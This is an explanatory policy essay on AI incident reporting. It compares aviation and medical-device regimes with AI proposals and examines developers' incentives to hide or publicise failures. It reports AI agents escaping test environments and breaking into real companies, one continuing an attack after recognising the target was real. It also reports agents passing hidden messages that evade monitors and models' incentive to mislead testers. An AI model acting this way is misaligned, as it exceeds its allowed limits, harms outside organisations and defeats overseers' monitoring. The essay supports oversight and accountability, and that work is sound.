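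Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, which matters to Anthropic because those laws apply to frontier developers. The framework behind the bill covers a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

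Here is how the main plans compare on Wei and Heim's seven choices:

| | ASRS | US medical devices | US guidance | Australia's plan | GovAI | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Mainly learning | Mainly accountability | Both | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Manufacturers to the FDA; hospitals to the FDA or manufacturer | Developers to affected parties, NIST and the NSA | Frontier AI companies to the government | Developers to regulators | Developers and evaluators to the Department of Commerce |
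| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Undecided | Safety | Safety |
| Stage of danger | Hazards and near misses | Harm, or a malfunction likely to cause it | Near misses and control incidents | Undecided | Near misses and harm | Major incidents; evaluators also report imminent dangers |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, then removed | Manufacturer named; hospital withheld | Known to the parties notified | Undecided | Not among the seven recommendations | Known to the department |
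| Next steps | Alerts, public database | Public database, recalls | Shared lessons, voluntary audit | Undecided | Investigation, checked repairs, shared lessons | In extreme cases, a court order to halt a model |

None of the AI reporting plans clearly covers violations of people's rights, such as a biased hiring decision, although these can count as serious incidents under the EU AI Act.

### Near-miss reports

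Near-miss reporting should transfer well to AI agents. A pilot can report a mistake only after noticing it, but an agent's transcript can record an event that nobody noticed at the time. For example, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records.

Sorting the reports will be harder. ASRS analysts already read hundreds of reports for every alert they issue. Automated monitors at a few AI companies could easily produce more reports than ASRS receives, and many would be false alarms. A severity scale would help, but the US agencies haven't written one yet.

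GovAI also proposes making near-miss reports mandatory, which aviation mostly avoids. Device manufacturers must already report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they judge for themselves which ones qualify, so GovAI's proposal would need a clearer test for which near misses to report.

### Safe harbour

An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended limiting how the government can use AI companies' voluntary disclosures in enforcement. This protection would resemble the FAA's ban on using pilots' reports against them. The government's November announcement didn't mention it, though the government has agreed to explore similar protections.

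Such a ban would probably suit AI better than the FAA's waiver of penalties, which is meant for honest mistakes, because a company that switches off safeguards for a test does so deliberately. The FAA also excludes accidents from both protections. If an AI safe harbour did the same, it could have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May but not the attack on Hugging Face.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that incident reporting could also expose companies to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because companies have to show in court that they acted reasonably. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* objects to a Senate proposal that would limit technology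 companies' liability more broadly.

A reasonable compromise would protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to courts. Victims could still prove their case, and companies would have less reason to leave things out of the report.

### A collector separate from the regulator

NIST and the NSA don't regulate AI developers, so sending them voluntary reports resembles sending pilots' reports to NASA. But reporting to NASA protects pilots only because the FAA can't use their reports. Companies will want to know whether NIST could pass their reports to an enforcement agency. One of the task force's vice chairs is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which, according to Shorouk News, had already paved the way for legal action against AI companies over product safety. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, and suggests that companies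 run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may protect them in court but could also reduce how much they share.

Under Anthropic's bill, the Department of Commerce would both receive the reports and be the only agency able to ask a judge to halt a model. NIST's voluntary channel would no longer be clearly separate from enforcement, because NIST is part of that department.

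Separation is also less useful in an emergency. If an agent is still inside someone's network, the report needs to reach people who can help stop it. AI therefore needs both kinds of channel, as aviation does.

### Independent investigation

Independent investigation is probably the most valuable aviation practice to adopt for AI, and the hardest to set up without new legal powers. The NTSB didn't need the FAA's permission to criticise it after the TWA crash, whereas METR could investigate only on terms agreed with OpenAI.

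GovAI would make outside investigations compulsory for serious cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends creating an independent agency to carry them out. The outside evaluators in Anthropic's bill would review developers regularly, which is closer to an audit than to a crash investigation.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give one government agency the power to investigate a model and then order all relevant developers to improve their procedures. Developers would find its conclusions hard to ignore. But the agency would also be judging the results of its own earlier orders, a conflict of interest that aviation avoids by keeping the NTSB separate from the FAA.

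### Follow-up of corrective actions

Medical device rules are more useful here because manufacturers must check that their corrective actions worked. The October guidance similarly advises developers to replay the recorded incident, confirm that the new controls would have caught it, and document the risk they are accepting before they restart.

Follow-up needs to reach every company with the same problem. METR noted that other developers' agents had also improvised message boards, so a repair at OpenAI alone would leave the hazard in place elsewhere. Ortega's agency could order every relevant developer to act, much as the FAA can with airlines. Under the voluntary guidance, other developers could read about the repair and choose not to act.

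### Whether any AI regime requires a hazard log

None of the proposals plainly requires a hazard log with an owner, controls and evidence for each hazard. The October guidance includes some of these elements. According to the National Law Review, developers should assess the risks before a training run or test, and start only when their leaders are satisfied with them. But one assessment can cover several runs, and the summary does not describe keeping a single record of each hazard until someone closes it. Australia's duty to manage serious risks could lead to a log or to a general policy document, depending on how the government drafts it.

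Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest among existing laws. It requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a documented risk management process throughout a system's life and to take account of what they learn after it goes on sale. ISO 14971 has similar requirements for medical devices. But Article 9 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it wouldn't normally cover tests of an unreleased general-purpose model.

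Ortega's proposal would connect the log to the reports more directly. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe enough, with evidence for each. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice attack a power grid, and a later test suggests that it can. The developer would have to report the result even if nobody had attacked anything.

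A developer could get around this by making vague claims, since they are harder to weaken. The proposal is also limited to national security and to publicly released systems, while most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model.

A hazard log could have helped OpenAI before that attack. An entry for "agents can communicate through shared services" would have connected what staff saw in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. A named senior person would then have had to accept the risk before the tests resumed on 7 July. That person might have accepted it anyway, but would have known about the message board.

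### How AI agents differ from planes and pumps

The same agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. If it breaks out of its test environment in 1 run out of 100, investigators need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakout. After a repair, they need about 300 runs without a breakout to show with the same confidence that the rate has fallen below 1 in 100. Replaying a recorded incident takes less work, but it only tests whether the controls would stop those particular actions, and the agent may try something else.

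One advantage of this variability is that developers can repeat a task thousands of times and measure how often it goes wrong. Engineers usually can't measure the failure rate of a hidden timing fault in an infusion pump this way. But the measured rate may not hold outside the test. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

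AI systems also change in more ways than most medical devices. A new tool or a change to an agent's instructions can make it more capable without altering the model, so a report that gives only the model's name is incomplete, like a pump report without a software version. The model itself also changes during training, so a repair could teach it to hide a fault, which repairing a pump can't do. The agencies therefore warn developers to avoid repairs that make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalised only the hidden messages its monitors caught, training could favour messages that the monitors missed.

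A pump has a narrow purpose, so a manufacturer can usually tell when it has malfunctioned. This is harder with a general-purpose agent, which might research medical spending one hour and fill in forms the next. The October definition avoids listing every possible failure by using the operator's limits as the test. But these include "implicit" limits, which people may disagree about afterwards. A human assistant would know without being told not to send a practice visa application to the real State Department, but it is less obvious which other rules an agent should infer.

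The largest difference from aviation is who controls the evidence. After a crash, the wreckage is usually outside the airline's control, and the NTSB can collect it. Most evidence of an AI agent's reasoning is on the developer's computers, and the developer can delete it in the ordinary course of business. Requiring developers to preserve this data would help only if investigators also had a right to see it.

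### Victims and models outside the frontier

The October guidance can be criticized for neglecting victims. It advises developers to notify affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but it is voluntary, so victims have no right to either. Even under this guidance, the Australian government could have waited 30 days for OpenAI's notice.

The definition of a control incident also leaves out many people whom AI might hurt. It would not cover a company that loses its data because an attacker hijacked an agent. It usually would not cover someone whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm either, because the guidance is about agents exceeding their limits. NIST may address some of these cases separately. *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST's May workshop, describes planned recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and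 public safety.

Rules that apply only to frontier developers can also miss incidents involving open models, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm (a program that spreads itself between machines) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

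Thresholds based on training may miss powerful systems too. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a developer can sometimes make up for less training by having a model attempt a problem many times or reason for longer. In one example, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, a hundredth of California's threshold.

There is still a case for starting with the largest developers, because they are few, they have staff who can investigate, and officials can realistically read their reports. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the supply chain to businesses that deploy models. American medical device rules expanded similarly, covering manufacturers first and hospitals later. A business using an open model to handle its accounts could report an incident much as a hospital does, but someone using one to spread a worm would not, so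 the victims would have to report it.

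## When the reporter is a competing developer

An AI developer has a reason to underreport its own failures and overreport a rival's. When it reports its own failure, it takes the blame, while rivals can use the report to fix the same flaw in their own systems. Reporting a failure in a competitor's model harms the developer much less and may win it customers.

### Why a developer might not report its own failure

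Suppose a developer finds that its agents can pass messages to one another through a shared server, and four rivals have the same flaw without knowing it. These invented numbers show what a public report would be worth to each of them:

| | The developer | Each rival | All five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the report | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Cost of the report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Net result | −8 | +4 | +8 |

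The report is worth 18 and costs 10, but the developer would lose 8 by making it, so it keeps quiet. The cost could include lawsuits, bad publicity and giving away clues about how its systems work. Tesla gave the risk of revealing such clues as a reason for withholding its crash data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

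All five companies would do better if each reported one such flaw. Each would lose 10 by reporting, but gain 2 from its own report and 16 from the other four reports, for a net gain of 8. But a company that kept quiet while the others reported would gain 16, so a promise to share is weak unless somebody can check that the companies are keeping it.

A large enough fine for silence could change the calculation. If a regulator discovers one hidden failure in five, the fine has to exceed 40 for its expected cost to outweigh the 8 that silence saves. A safe harbour instead lowers the cost of reporting, which in this example would have to fall below 2. Legal protection alone would probably struggle to achieve that, because customers could still learn of the failure from the news. ASRS avoids the problem by removing pilots' names, but anonymity is harder to preserve in an industry with only a handful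 of leading companies.

### When disclosure helps the company that makes it

When a company announces that its agent broke into three businesses, it also tells investors and governments that the agent is good at hacking. If that publicity were worth 9, the developer in the example would gain 11 and lose 10 by reporting, so it would publish. It would get no such benefit from reporting that an ordinary bug had deleted a customer's files. Public reports could therefore overrepresent the failures that make models look powerful.

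A company's disclosures can also support the case for rules that suit it. Anthropic reported break-ins by its models in July 2026. Its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, and its draft bill would have overridden some state laws that apply to it. Some smaller AI companies say more regulation would make it harder for them to compete with larger ones, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, who argued against new regulation, also have commercial interests.

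None of this shows that a particular disclosure is false. Readers can still look for details that outsiders could check and for admissions that don't benefit the developer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) admits that one of its models kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. That admission is more convincing than the post's list of ways Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's.

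### How much to believe a rival's report

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a certain flaw. A careful tester and a competitor each report 80 of those 100, but the competitor is quicker to see a flaw where there is none:

| | Careful tester | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 80 | 80 |
| False reports about the 900 sound models | 45 (5%) | 180 (20%) |
| Share of reports that are correct | 80 of 125, or 64% | 80 of 260, or 31% |

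The competitor finds just as many real flaws as the careful tester, so ignoring its reports would be a mistake. Its report raises the chance that a model has the flaw from 10% to 31%, which is a good reason to test the model again. If the careful tester then reports the same flaw, the chance rises to 88%, because both would report 64 of the flawed models but only 9 of the sound ones. This assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If the reports came from two competitors with the same reason to exaggerate, the second would add much less.

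The accuser's motive matters less if others can repeat the test. After the Tyler overdoses, Fritz Hager wrote down how to make the Therac-25 fail, so AECL had to accept that it could. Likewise, a developer that publishes its prompts and settings lets the accused company confirm the flaw or find a mistake in the test.

Competitors that test each other regularly could also become too lenient, since each knows the others will test it too. If a tester reported only 40% of real flaws instead of 80%, with 5% false reports, the chance that a model with a clean result had the flaw would rise from about 2% to 7%.

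### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy and were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

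Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most credible of these findings, because the company had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. The criticisms are harder to judge because each company used its own tests and may already have corrected its own models for the faults those tests detect. A rival's model would then look worse even if the tester were fair.

Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the companies tested only models that were already public. Their tests could therefore find flaws that users were already exposed to, but couldn't stop a dangerous model from being released. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show each company what the other was about to sell.

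### Accusations that Chinese companies copied US models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges.

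DeepSeek's researchers replied to the earlier accusation in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They said they had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but that web pages they had collected contained many of them. Other critics replied that US developers had trained on people's writing without permission. That charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't help establish whether the copying took place.

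DeepSeek's explanation could account for a model that sounds like ChatGPT but not for thousands of fake accounts, so Anthropic's accusation is stronger if its records are accurate. But Anthropic holds those records, so outsiders can't easily check who ran the accounts or whether anyone trained a model on the answers. The accusers would also benefit if governments restricted their Chinese competitors. An independent examiner with access to the records could settle some of this without publishing customers' data.

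OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since used the Frontier Model Forum to help one another detect and block such copying, according to the OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies*, an automated summary of news coverage. The OECD's monitor classified this as a hazard because the coverage described possible harms, such as copied models that lack safeguards, but no specific case of harm.

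The three companies have a much stronger incentive to share this information than to report their own mistakes. A company that describes a suspicious account admits little about itself, and all three benefit if the copying stops.

### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for several competing developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during its tests. Their task was to retrieve hidden information from fictional companies on a simulated network. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. These cases were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents found their own way out.

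The dates below come from Anthropic, OpenAI (2026), The Business Times and Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's earliest break-in |
| May | Google's break-ins |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
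| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, but can't reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular tells Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case after a press report |
| 18 September | Google confirms its cases after a press report |

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs. Eight days after the announcement, Irregular told OpenAI about a different break-in by OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company contained the problem after working with one of its customers, which was probably Anthropic. If so, OpenAI's report about one failure helped OpenAI learn of another. The invented example put a developer's gain from its own report at only 2, and OpenAI's gain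 may have been larger.

Anthropic's decision to publish also shows that a developer won't necessarily stay silent. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. But by 27 July they and Irregular knew, and Irregular had other customers to warn, so Anthropic couldn't count on keeping the matter secret. Publishing early let it give its own account before anyone else did.

### Why Google waited

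Google made no public statement for about seven weeks after Irregular told it that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during tests. In one test, Gemini guessed a password and got into the systems of a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In two others, it found other companies' login details in public code repositories and used them. Google said it had told the three companies and the federal authorities. It didn't think the case warranted a public announcement, because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped when it identified the systems as real, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

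Google had a point, because the people most directly affected knew and Irregular had already fixed the fault. But its silence left the public believing that three developers had been affected instead of four. Google also withheld a useful comparison. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real company, so the customers' records could show how different models behave in nearly the same situation.

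Each developer has instead described its own model's behaviour. Google said that Gemini "acted appropriately". Anthropic said that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, that Opus 4.7 continued, and that Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reduced this to a contrast between Gemini, which stopped, and Claude, which did not. Anthropic looked worse in that comparison, although it had published the more detailed account. An investigator with all four companies' transcripts could make a fairer comparison, but nobody outside the companies and Irregular is known to have them. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review of its own incidents with METR.

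### What the shared evaluator could have told the public

Irregular was the only company that could have seen the whole pattern. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A developer that checked 1,000 of its own runs would therefore have had at most about a 10% chance of seeing one. Yet Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July.

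Irregular then warned the other developers within days, but it was much less open with the public. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August the company refused to say whether any other customers had been affected. In its own account, published later that month, Irregular says it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not commented, so a reader would have assumed that the customers who had were the only ones affected.

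Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular says that the problem came from a single test scenario and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one involved the company that shared the fictional target's name. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company.

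Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with the same cause can still be separate incidents. He also criticised Irregular for giving no dates, no named owners for its corrective actions and no way for outsiders to check them, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A good hazard log would include all three.

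An evaluator that depends on competing developers for its income has good reasons to be discreet, and its contracts may require it. The UK government's AI Security Institute published far more when models misbehaved in its own tests that July. It named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review. OpenAI says the institute found 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, the model reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Neither developer could have understood that event fully from its own records.

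### Remedies from other industries

Section 803.22 of the FDA's reporting rules covers complaints sent to the wrong company. If a hospital tells one pump manufacturer about an injury involving another's pump, the first manufacturer must forward the complaint to the FDA with a letter explaining the mistake. It doesn't have to judge its competitor's product, so its motives matter less. A similar AI rule would cover a customer who complained to OpenAI about an agent that turned out to be Anthropic's. It wouldn't cover flaws that a developer found by testing a rival's model, because those aren't misdirected complaints.

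**Pooling data.** Since 2007, US airlines have contributed flight data and crews' safety reports to a shared programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit, holds and analyses the data. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry's, but it can't look up a particular competitor's. The FAA sees the combined results and has agreed not to use the programme to punish airlines.

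Pooling would have suited the Irregular cases, where each developer had seen few incidents or none. It works less well in a small industry. If only two companies contribute to an average, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. This is harder with five companies, but a detailed description of an incident may still reveal which model was involved. The organisation holding the data would also need to be commercially independent of the developers, which Irregular was not.

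US nuclear operators review each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years. The institute grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so a manager with a poor grade has to face his peers. The grades can also affect a plant's insurance costs.

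Nuclear operators cooperate partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about one another's mistakes. But many nuclear operators served separate regions and weren't competing for customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's systems would learn things that could help OpenAI sell its next model. Retired staff or government experts could do some of these inspections with less conflict of interest.

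In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum lists nine permitted uses of this information, all related to safety or security. For example, a member could use a rival's warning to improve its safeguards, but not to design a sales campaign.

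The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Outsiders can't check these claims, because the Forum hasn't published what its members shared or how often. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of how the Forum's information-sharing agreement is used "unclear". It also found no public evidence that xAI, which was not a member, systematically shared incident data with other developers.

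The four developers in the Irregular cases were all members of the Forum. None of the published accounts mentions a warning through it, and OpenAI and Meta both say they heard from Irregular. The agreement may not have covered the problem, since a badly configured test isn't clearly a flaw in a model, a threat or a dangerous capability. Members may also have shared more than they disclosed. The public record shows members using the Forum to share jailbreaks and fight copying, but not to report their own accidents to one another.

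The Forum wants mandatory reporting to use narrow definitions, partly so that officials don't receive too many minor reports, and thinks voluntary sharing is usually better for near misses. Its members would be subject to any mandatory rules, so they also benefit from narrow definitions.

| Remedy | What stays secret | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded device complaints | Names of patients | The public |
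| Pooled airline data | Each airline's own results | Other airlines and the public |
| Nuclear peer reviews | Reports and grades | The public |
| Frontier Model Forum | What members share | Non-members and the public; regular sharing with governments is still only a plan |

### What antitrust law permits

Developers sometimes cite antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, as a reason to be cautious about working together. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

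Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The risk rises if the reports include commercial information such as prices or release dates, but a description of how an agent escaped its test environment could usually leave those out. Competitors that share information about suspected copying should be more careful, because an agreement to refuse the same customers could itself raise antitrust questions.

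An agreement to pause development is much riskier. If five developers promise to stop training whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability, they are agreeing to limit what they produce, and courts normally treat that as illegal in itself. Felstead goes through four versions of the idea, which come from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

- A developer that decides to pause entirely on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk.
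- Developers that sign a contract to pause together face a considerable risk.
- Developers that each promise a shared auditor to pause when it tells them to may still be restricting output together, though they have a better argument for the rule of reason.
- Developers that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

Lawyers can disagree about how courts would treat the middle two cases. The Supreme Court has applied the rule of reason to some restrictions on output, as in college sports, where teams can't compete without agreeing on rules. A developer could argue that an agreed safety pause should be judged the same way. An opponent could reply that AI companies can sell models without such an agreement, and that "safety" would be an excuse for keeping a rival's product off the market.

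People also disagree about how much guidance companies need. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, wants the agencies to bring the guidelines back with explicit protection for AI safety work. Such guidelines would reassure companies but wouldn't bind the private parties who bring most antitrust lawsuits.

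Existing laws give some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers certain AI research, but thinks an explicit one would be safer. The 2015 law is also unreliable, because Congress let it lapse in 2025 and at first renewed it for only a few months.

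The Law Reform Institute has drafted a broader exemption, which Felstead supports, for any exchange of information meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. The best argument against the exemption is its breadth, since companies could describe much commercially useful information as relevant to safety. The draft tries to address this by letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

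Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it is a weak excuse for a company that hides its own failures. Google did not need its rivals' consent, or an exemption from Congress, to announce what Gemini had done.
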